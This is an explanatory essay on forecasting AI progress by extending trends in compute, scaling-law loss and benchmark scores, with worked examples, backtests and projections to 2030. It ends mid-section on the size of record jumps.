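# Forecasting AI progress by extending trends: how the forecasts are built, how they have been tested, and why they still surprise

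## What a trend-based forecast is

To make a trend-based forecast of AI progress, a forecaster measures how fast something has been rising, such as the computing power that developers use to train their largest models, and assumes that it will keep rising at that rate until some future date. This is usually called trend extrapolation. Two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, track many of the series that forecasters extend, including training compute and scores on standard tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that similar methods have done reasonably well in neighbouring areas, and gives Moore's law for computer chips as its example.

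Most people forecast AI progress, usually without noticing, by taking today's best systems and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. In his 2023 essay *What will GPT 2030 look like?*, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this a zeroth-order forecast. To make a first-order forecast, a forecaster measures the past rate of progress and extends it, then considers reasons why progress might slow down or speed up. The names come from the mathematics of approximation, where the zeroth-order estimate of a curve uses only its present height and the first-order estimate also uses its slope.

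Steinhardt objects that the zeroth-order habit relies on a sense of what "feels reasonable", which is prone to bias and will produce forecasts that are too low in a fast-moving field. This can happen because someone who adjusts by feel starts from the present and stops at the first point that seems different enough, without tying the size of that step to how far the field moves in a year. Steinhardt concedes in a footnote that even a zeroth-order forecast helps if the forecaster knows the present well.

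Steinhardt's forecasting course uses the same words slightly differently. In the chapter *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a zeroth-order forecast assumes that the world stays roughly constant. For example, a student can estimate how long this week's homework will take by averaging the times for the last few assignments. A reader of *Forecasting zeroth and first order*, the version of the chapter on the forum LessWrong, wrote both kinds of forecast as regression models. The zeroth-order model is Y = b₀, an average, and the first-order model is Y = b₀ + b₁X, an average plus a slope.

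Neither zeroth-order nor first-order forecasts are always more accurate. In February 2020, the zeroth-order expectation was that daily life in late March would look like daily life in mid-February. A first-order forecast of Covid cases contradicted this and was right. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035. In this case, Steinhardt favors the zeroth-order forecast for the economy over the first-order forecast for Tesla. He leaves the general rule for choosing between them as an exercise for his students.

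### Building the forecast

Every trend-based forecast follows the same steps. The forecaster chooses a quantity, finds a scale on which its trend is a straight line, fits a line to the data, extends it, puts an uncertainty interval around the result, and adjusts for known reasons to expect a speedup or a slowdown.

The choice of which quantity to extend can determine the forecast. In late February 2020, a line through the number of free intensive-care beds would have predicted almost no change, while a line through case counts predicted trouble. As Cold Takes' *Are we trending toward transformative AI* observes, climate forecasters extend greenhouse gas emissions and work out temperatures from there, because the temperature record alone would suggest less warming. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much progress towards human-level ability the field had made in 20 years,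 extended their answers, and arrived at a century or longer. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives this as an example of the extrapolation that economists often prefer. People who now forecast human-level AI within a few years are also extending a trend, but in a different quantity from Hanson's.

Forecasters also face a trade-off between what is easy to extend and what people want to know. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the companion website to a book on AI risk, gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity follows a smooth trend, but nobody could have said in advance which perplexity corresponds to which standard of chess. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives most weight to "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up coding, partly on the grounds that it is clearer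 what level of uplift would amount to full automation of coding. It acknowledges that the length of tasks a model can complete is easier to measure.

Next comes the scale. Many quantities in AI grow exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The formula is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

where x₀ is the value today, t is the time that has passed, and T is the doubling time. Take an invented case: a program can proofread 8 pages before it makes a mistake, and that number doubles every 6 months. After 36 months it has doubled six times, so the program can manage 8 · 2⁶ = 512 pages.

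| Months from now | Pages | Base-2 logarithm of pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 32 | 5 |
| 24 | 128 | 7 |
| 36 | 512 | 9 |

The number of pages rises by more each year, but its base-2 logarithm rises by 2 every year. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula shows why: log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. Someone who saw the number of pages go from 8 to 32 in the first year and assumed it would keep rising by 24 a year would expect 80 pages at the end of the third.

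Fitting the slope is surprisingly difficult. Steinhardt's chapter states that the computation in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. In a footnote, he compares the record-holder when he first gave the lecture, at 1.35 × 10²⁴ operations, with the record-holder a year later, at 2.53 × 10²⁴, and suggests that the recent rate was closer to twofold. Two record-holders are weak evidence for a slope, but the difference between the rates is large. Over four years, tenfold annual growth multiplies a quantity by 10,000, while twofold growth multiplies it by 16. Judging a trend by eye is also unreliable. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of course notes from Duke University, warns that series made of purely random steps often appear to have significant trends, and advises forecasters to use theory and outside information before deciding that a series has a drift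 at all.

Extending the line then takes only arithmetic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability score and finds that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, their score would rise 1.65 units in three years, reaching around 4.4 by October 2028.

### Medians, intervals and calibration

A single number like 4.4 doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so forecasters usually give a median and an interval. The median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. An 80% interval is a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

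Exponential growth makes these intervals lopsided. Suppose the forecaster thinks the proofreading program's doubling time is equally likely to be above or below 6 months, and has an 80% chance of being between 4 and 9 months. The median forecast for the third year is still 512 pages, but the 80% interval runs from 128 to 4,096 pages, a 32-fold range that extends much further above the median than below it.

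The interval should widen as the forecast reaches further ahead. According to the Duke notes, if a series takes independent random steps around a steady drift, the standard error of a forecast k steps ahead is √k times that of a forecast one step ahead. With yearly steps, it doubles by the fourth year. This rule covers only the random steps. The error caused by a wrong slope grows in proportion to the distance, so by the fourth year it is four times as large as in the first.

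The method itself can also be wrong. *Turning Considerations into Probabilities* (Steinhardt, 2024) works through a forecast from December 2021 of when Covid hospitalisations in the UK would peak. Steinhardt started from 21 December and added 10 days for cases to peak (4.1 doublings at 2.4 days each), 9 days for hospitalisations to follow, and 3 days because the question used a seven-day average, which gave 12 January. To get an interval, he asks how wrong each term could be, and then how likely it is that adding these terms is the wrong way to approach the problem.

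People tend to understate how uncertain their forecasts are. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, reports that intervals tend to be too narrow because models often predict new data less accurately than their fit to the old data would suggest. Steinhardt says the ranges in his forecast for 2030 are probably too narrow as well, because he worked out only the mainline case.

Calibration is the test of whether stated probabilities mean anything. Hernandez and Ding, in *Why Care About Forecasting?*, explain that a forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 90% chance happen nine times in ten, and the events she gives 50% happen half the time. Similarly, over dozens of questions, her 80% intervals should contain the answer about 80% of the time. If they contain it every time, she has made them too wide. A forecast can be calibrated but too vague to help anyone. NFIDD's *Forecast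 evaluation*, from a course on forecasting infectious disease, notes that predicting "anything can happen" might be correct but isn't very useful. A good forecaster wants the narrowest intervals that stay calibrated. One miss is weak evidence about her skill, which can only be judged from her record over many questions.

### Adjusting for what the forecaster knows

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls its own extension "naive", since the calculation doesn't account for what drives the trend. The drivers could weaken, or they could strengthen if AI systems begin to do much of AI research. A first-order forecast in Steinhardt's full sense includes some judgement about both possibilities.

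Forecasters often base the adjustment for a slowdown on a hard limit. Tesla can't be larger than the economy that contains it, and a test score can't go above 100%. Where the limit is obvious, they often replace the exponential with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens. Steinhardt thinks people use sigmoids too readily, because growth in many cases just continues at a slower pace, and that most people underestimate how long trends last. For AI, the nearest limit may be money and people. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that investment in computing power and algorithmic research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. If that's right, a forecast for 2028 might need little adjustment, but anyone forecasting for 2035 has to judge whether AI will by then be sustaining its own progress.

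### What "without assuming breakthroughs" means

A trend-based forecast assumes that researchers will keep making discoveries, and that these will add as much progress per year as they did in the past. The slope of the trend already includes the effects of earlier discoveries, so a forecaster who expected no more of them would have to draw a flatter line. People often describe trend forecasts as assuming no breakthroughs, which is right in the sense that the forecaster doesn't name a particular discovery that must happen first.

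How safe that assumption is depends partly on whether past progress came from many modest discoveries or a few very large ones, and estimates differ widely. The best-studied case is the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares 103 transformer models with 127 others and finds that the design is worth about a sevenfold increase in computing power. All algorithmic improvements over nine years were together worth about a 20,000-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's share is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%, which is nearly two years' worth of progress.

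*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the transformer's share at 72%, measured on a logarithmic scale. It finds that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale, and that at 2023 computing budgets the switch accounts for a 352-fold gain out of about 3,360-fold. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and training data. The 352-fold figure deserves some caution because it is extrapolated from smaller models. If it's roughly right, "the same rate of discovery" means something like another transformer every decade, and one event is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the true share is nearer 20%, the slope averages over many smaller advances and is much more trustworthy.

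*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes the opposite assumption. It splits progress into a base component and a "reasoning" component, and lets each level off. Reasoning here means training models to work through a problem at length before they answer. The fitted turning point for base capabilities falls on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The paper projects that reasoning will pass its own turning point soon, after which capabilities will plateau unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. It acknowledges that its forecasting model assumes this plateau. Because there are so few AI models to fit, the paper judges the curve by how well it matches the data it was fitted to, and Chatfield's warning applies to that kind of evidence.

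*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that extending a trend settles nothing without a causal account of why it should continue, because the answer "is not in the chart". This has some merit, as the Tesla example shows, but causal accounts can also leave things out. If the two-component model is right, someone in mid-2024 who understood exactly why base models were improving, and saw that this improvement was about to slow, would have predicted a stall and been wrong, because reasoning took over as the source of progress. Extending the trend would have given a better forecast. This is one case, and it doesn't guarantee that a third source of progress will arrive in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

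Discoveries can also make new tasks possible, for which there is no trend to extend yet. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. He reprints a 2016 table in which Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, listed what AI could do at the time. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation. Anyone who extended only the abilities in it would have missed most of what people now use AI for.

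### Two kinds of surprise

Steinhardt's essay describes two surprises. Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, did better than he and many competitive forecasters had expected. Later, he extended the trends to 2030 and was surprised by his own forecast.

In the Minerva case, the outcome surprised a forecaster. Such a surprise should be judged against the interval the forecaster gave beforehand. Some surprises are to be expected, since one outcome in five should fall outside a calibrated 80% interval. If many more fall outside, mostly on the same side, the slope or the interval was wrong.

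The 2030 forecast surprised its own author. This kind of surprise comes from a clash between the extended line and the reader's own picture of the future, which is usually a zeroth-order one. It isn't evidence that the forecast is right or wrong. The Tesla projection startles people too, and they are correct to reject it. The surprise can also persist after the reader accepts the argument. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who grow much more worried each time a better model comes out, though they could have predicted that one would. Carlsmith himself accepted the case for taking advanced AI seriously years before he felt it at a gut level. Steinhardt wanted his readers to be surprised early, while there was still time to prepare.

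Professional forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for AI progress over the year. Ten months before they fell due, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

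## Forecasting from computing power and scaling laws

Many forecasters start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Developers also have to order chips and electricity well in advance, which makes the compute trend easier to extend than most other trends in AI. It's harder to work out how much a model improves with more compute, which researchers study with scaling laws.

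### How a scaling law works

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a better predictor has a lower loss. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, use this one:

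L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and a finite amount of training text. They shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero.

A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, links both quantities to training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derive it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting operations. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 6N per token.

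To predict a large run's loss, a developer trains a series of much smaller models by the same method, fits a curve to their losses, and extends it to the large run's compute. This works if the part of the loss that more compute can remove follows a power law, meaning that it falls by the same fraction each time compute grows tenfold and forms a straight line on logarithmic axes.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and GPT-4

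Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell smoothly over the whole range. Doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5% when data was plentiful, and using ten times the compute, allocated well, lowered it by about 11%.

They also concluded that developers should use extra compute mainly to train larger models, because larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems odd at first, since the fitted loss falls faster with data than with parameters.

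Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. Their three estimates all implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

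The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. They used the same learning-rate schedule however long a run lasted, which made short runs look worse than necessary, and many of their models were very small. Their curves were smooth over many orders of magnitude, but the advice developers took from them was wrong.

The Chinchilla formula had problems too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new fit gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the researchers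 probably had fewer than 500. Steinhardt uses the Chinchilla law in his forecast for 2030.

Putting the two models into the corrected formula shows where Chinchilla's advantage came from:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for finite model size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla loses a little by being smaller and gains more by reading more text.

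The best-known use of small runs to predict a large one is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted their losses to a curve that levels off at a minimum as compute increases. The curve very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without looking at its partial results.

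OpenAI also tried to predict a more practical measure, the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a programming test. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It reports that most of these predictions were accurate, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The method needs problems that even the small models sometimes solve, so it is of little use for predicting abilities that small models lack. OpenAI recorded the predictions before training finished but published them only with the results. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or compute.

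### Extending compute to 2030

Scaling laws don't predict how much compute developers will have. *AI in 2030* tries to estimate this by extending the trend in compute and checking whether the world could supply what the trend requires. Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the subject, commissioned the report, though its authors present the conclusions as their own.

Epoch AI argues that compute drives AI progress, because the most important new algorithms tend to be those that let developers use more of it. It therefore assumes compute will keep growing unless there is an obvious reason it can't. Someone extending the trend in 2020 could have predicted the size of 2024's largest training run reasonably well. The trend also continued after the transformer was introduced, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one method of building models.

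Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* extends trends to 2030 and projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters that cost over $100 billion. The largest cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that many operations.

Funding is the least certain requirement. The leading AI companies' revenues have been roughly tripling each year, and at that rate they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to justify such clusters. Epoch AI finds that spending plans are consistent with the trend until 2028. After that, the forecast depends on investors continuing to believe that larger models will pay for themselves, and they might stop if progress stalled for a year or two.

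The largest runs used over 100 megawatts of power in 2025, and their power use has been growing 2.1-fold a year. By 2030 they would need around 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could cause a slowdown. Developers can partly avoid the problem by spreading a run over several sites, and they can add power quickly with solar panels and batteries or with off-grid gas turbines. According to the summary, power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and is probably a solvable problem afterwards.

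Data looks like a tighter constraint under the Chinchilla rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with 29 trillion parameters on nearly 580 trillion tokens. Epoch AI puts the world's stock of public human-written text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, so a single run could need most of that text, or more than exists. According to the report, developers will probably make up the difference with images, video and AI-generated text. Generated text is most useful where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is still unclear whether it helps as much in other areas.

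The check on chips is the most informative. The total computing power of the world's installed leading AI chips has been growing 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training run. One frontier run occupies only about 2.5% of this stock while it is operating, so Epoch AI is not worried, but the share rises each year that training compute grows faster than the stock. If runs don't get much longer, fourfold annual growth in training compute would take the share to about 40% after five years, and fivefold growth would take it to 120%, which is impossible. At threefold growth, the share would still be under 10%.

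### Threefold or fivefold growth

The projection of 10²⁹ FLOP may be more cautious than it sounds. Outside estimates put the training compute for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁹ from there in five years would require a 200-fold increase, or about threefold growth a year (200^(1/5) ≈ 2.9). If the recent growth of four- to fivefold a year continued from the Grok 4 estimate, the largest training run would pass 10²⁹ FLOP around the start of 2029.

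Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Epoch AI describes 10²⁹ FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, so its line starts near 10²⁶. A 1,000-fold increase over five years is fourfold a year, in line with the historical trend. The same endpoint can therefore mean that the trend continued or that it slowed markedly, depending on how much compute the best models of 2025 used, which developers often don't publish.

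The slower rate also fits the report's other figures better. Training costs have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of operations a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold a year. Together these imply that training compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, before any gains from using chips more efficiently. On this evidence, 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 seems a reasonable central estimate, but a forecaster who extends fivefold growth to 2030 needs to explain how enough chips will be supplied.

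### Setting cases around a median

A forecast of the largest training run doesn't show how many developers will train at a given scale, which matters for laws that apply above a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to pass that threshold. The median projection is 235 such models by 2030.

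To get a range, Epoch AI varies how much developers invest in the largest cluster, how many notable models appear each year, and how many of those use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. For each, it considers how far future values could plausibly depart from the past trend.

| Case | Largest cluster, 2030 | Notable models, 2030 | Close to the largest run | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
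|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

In the conservative case, developers finish the clusters they were already building in 2025, are disappointed with the results, and stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive case, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. These cases are "plausible extremes", not the ends of an 80% interval, and Epoch AI doesn't say how likely the outcome is to fall between them.

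The first versions of the median and aggressive cases required more electricity than Epoch AI thought the world could supply, so it cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median case and from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive case. Even after these cuts, training alone would need about 50 gigawatts in the median case, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have by 2030, and 700 gigawatts in the aggressive case.

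After the cut, the median case no longer matches Epoch AI's description of it as a continuation of 4.6-fold annual growth in compute. The cost of its clusters starts at about $3 billion in early 2025 and needs to grow only about 2.3-fold a year to reach $200 billion by 2030. With better chips (1.3-fold a year) and longer runs (13% a year), compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, so checking the resources again brings the forecast closer to threefold growth than to fivefold.

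Epoch AI backtested the method by fitting it to older data and predicting how many models would appear in 2024 above each of four compute thresholds. Predictions from the 2022 data were wrong by 5 models on average, and those from the 2019 data by 8.5. This is encouraging, since the 2019 data predate GPT-3. But the backtest used a simpler version of the method that extended the compute trend directly, so it doesn't test the assumptions about investment that separate the three cases.

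### When compute goes elsewhere or slows down

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. It hasn't published the training compute of either, but GPT-5 probably used less. GPT-5 was still more capable, and overall capability stayed on trend. Anyone forecasting OpenAI's progress from the training compute of each new model would have expected capability to fall.

Larger runs were still producing better models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than its predecessor GPT-4o, and Epoch AI judges that this was roughly the gain to expect from its extra compute. But OpenAI had found a better use for additional effort. Developers were putting more into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and especially into reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers. They were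 also running large numbers of experiments. A forecaster who counts only the largest run will miss these inputs, so it may be better to extend the trend in a company's total research compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this approach. Their measure of capability is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve as researchers use more compute for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the horizon's growth rate is

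g(horizon) = ε × (1 + r) × g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. Both are constants, so the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. If growth in compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves it on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every fourteen months instead.

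They then applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, which journalists had reported in September 2025. The projections have compute growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slowing. Models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

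The evidence for proportionality is reasonable but thin. Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developers had kept the algorithms nearly fixed while varying compute. Most of the time horizons were estimates from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, a common slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after also correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. There were signs that the gains shrink at the top end. If they do, week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

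The forecast depends most on the assumption that experiments, rather than researchers, limit how fast algorithms improve. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But Whitfill and colleagues say the forecast no longer applies if AI systems begin to do research well enough to improve algorithms without more compute. A slowdown in compute after 2028 would delay capabilities a great deal if AI systems can't do this by then, and perhaps very little if they can.

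### From lower loss to particular tasks

If a developer trains a model with 10²⁹ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a predicted loss of about 1.836, compared with 1.974 for Chinchilla, which used 170,000 times less compute. The geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 16%. The loss would be only 0.018 above the floor, a gap smaller than the floor's standard error of 0.03.

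This extends the formula far beyond the runs it describes. Even if 1.836 were exactly right, nobody could tell from it which tasks the model would be able to do. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, has the same drawback.

Test scores are harder to predict than loss, even when the test is simple. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models put on the wrong answers. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20%, which lowers its loss on that answer. But if it also raises the probability of a wrong answer from 5% to 30%, it will now get the question wrong.

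Compute also predicts performance only loosely when comparing models from different developers. Epoch AI reports that training compute accounts for 45% of the variation in GPQA scores. Erdil's caution about tasks that AI can't yet do also applies to forecasts from compute. While models are still guessing at random, it is hard to tell how much more compute they need, and some abilities have appeared abruptly. Epoch AI therefore uses compute to project what developers will build and spend, and extends trends in individual benchmark scores to project what models will be able to do.

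## Forecasting from benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score shows how many of them it can do, so scores are closer to what people want to know than compute or loss. But trends in scores are hard to extend because scores have a maximum, and models now often get near it within a year or two of a benchmark's release.

### Fitting a curve to a bounded score

Neither an exponential nor a straight line suits a score, because both eventually pass 100%. Forecasters usually fit a logistic curve instead, a sigmoid that is steepest halfway to the maximum:

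p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here p is the score as a fraction of the maximum, t is time, a sets where the curve starts, and b sets how fast it climbs. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

The left-hand side, called the logit, is the logarithm of the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale the curve becomes a straight line, which the forecaster can fit and extend like any other trend.

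Take an invented test on which the odds grow ninefold every year, which adds 2.2 to the logit each time:

| Year | Odds | Logit | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 81 | −4.4 | 1.2% | |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 40 |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 90% | 40 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 4.4 | 98.8% | 9 |

The models improve at the same rate throughout, but someone watching only the percentages might think in year 1 that progress was slow and in year 4 that it had stalled.

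Small differences near the ends of the curve are hard to interpret. On a test with 43 questions, going from 21 right answers to 22 adds about 0.09 to the logit, while going from 41 to 42 adds about 0.72. A single lucky answer near the top counts as about eight times as much progress as one in the middle, so a saturated benchmark is of little use for estimating a slope.

The formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%. But guessing on a four-option test earns about 25%, and mistakes in a test's answer key may keep the highest achievable score well below 100%. The forecaster has to set both limits before fitting the formula.

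### Testing the fits on past models

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted curves relating scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to training compute rather than time. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, he could predict the total score but not the scores on individual tasks. This could be because errors on separate tasks are partly independent and so cancel out in the average. It's inconvenient because people often want a forecast for a particular task.

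Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had more success with individual tasks. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, they kept Owen's logistic curve but replaced compute with abilities inferred from other benchmarks. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in much the same way. One general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained about 97%. Within a family, the general factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, which helps explain why compute alone predicts poorly across developers.

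Ruan and colleagues then fitted a curve relating the three factors to scores on each new task. They fitted it using only the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and predicted the scores of the 30 models trained with more. The tasks included several on which larger models had seemed to gain an ability abruptly, such as unscrambling words. With dozens of models instead of the usual handful, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. They could often use models that scored barely better than chance to predict where a curve would rise. Predictions based on compute had much larger errors.

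They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them against 20 newer models that September. Their evidence is weaker for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They accurately predicted GPT-4's score from less capable models, but they had only one or two held-out models to test on each agent benchmark.

The method does not forecast when models will reach a given score, because it can predict a new model's score on one benchmark only after someone has tested that model on others.

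Pimpale and colleagues added dates by comparing six ways of forecasting the best score at a given time. Two went straight from compute or release date to the score. The other four predicted a general measure of ability first, and then the score from that. One such measure was Ruan and colleagues' general factor. The other was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and predicted the next one. These are the root-mean-square errors for the best models, in percentage points:

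| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from a model's release date. The date doesn't itself make a model better, but Pimpale and colleagues think it works as a predictor because it tracks both growing compute and improving algorithms. The errors were measured on few models and short forecasts, some only two months ahead, so they don't show how well the methods work over a year.

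### The SWE-bench forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They used Elo ratings as an intermediate step because nearly all the leading models have them. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. They therefore gave two forecasts, 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available. They warned that both might be too low because most of their data came from before reasoning models.

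The higher forecast was slightly too high. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and was among the leading models the following January. The six-point error over eleven months is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest.

However, the benchmark had serious faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That's about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This can raise scores, because a model that remembers the original solution may pass even a faulty test.

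How much a model can still improve on a benchmark depends on the highest score it can achieve. A score of 80% has a logit of 1.4 if the maximum is 100%, which leaves considerable room for improvement, but a logit of 3.0 if the maximum is 84%, because the benchmark is then nearly saturated. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 100%, so some of the points they forecast may have been impossible to gain for a model that hadn't seen the answers.

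### How large the next jump will be

The fitted curves are smooth, but records advance in jumps. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied the size of these jumps using 1,552 improvements to the best scores on 435 benchmarks, up to November 2021. They measured each gain on the logit scale and fitted

ln(gain) = α + β ln(n) + noise

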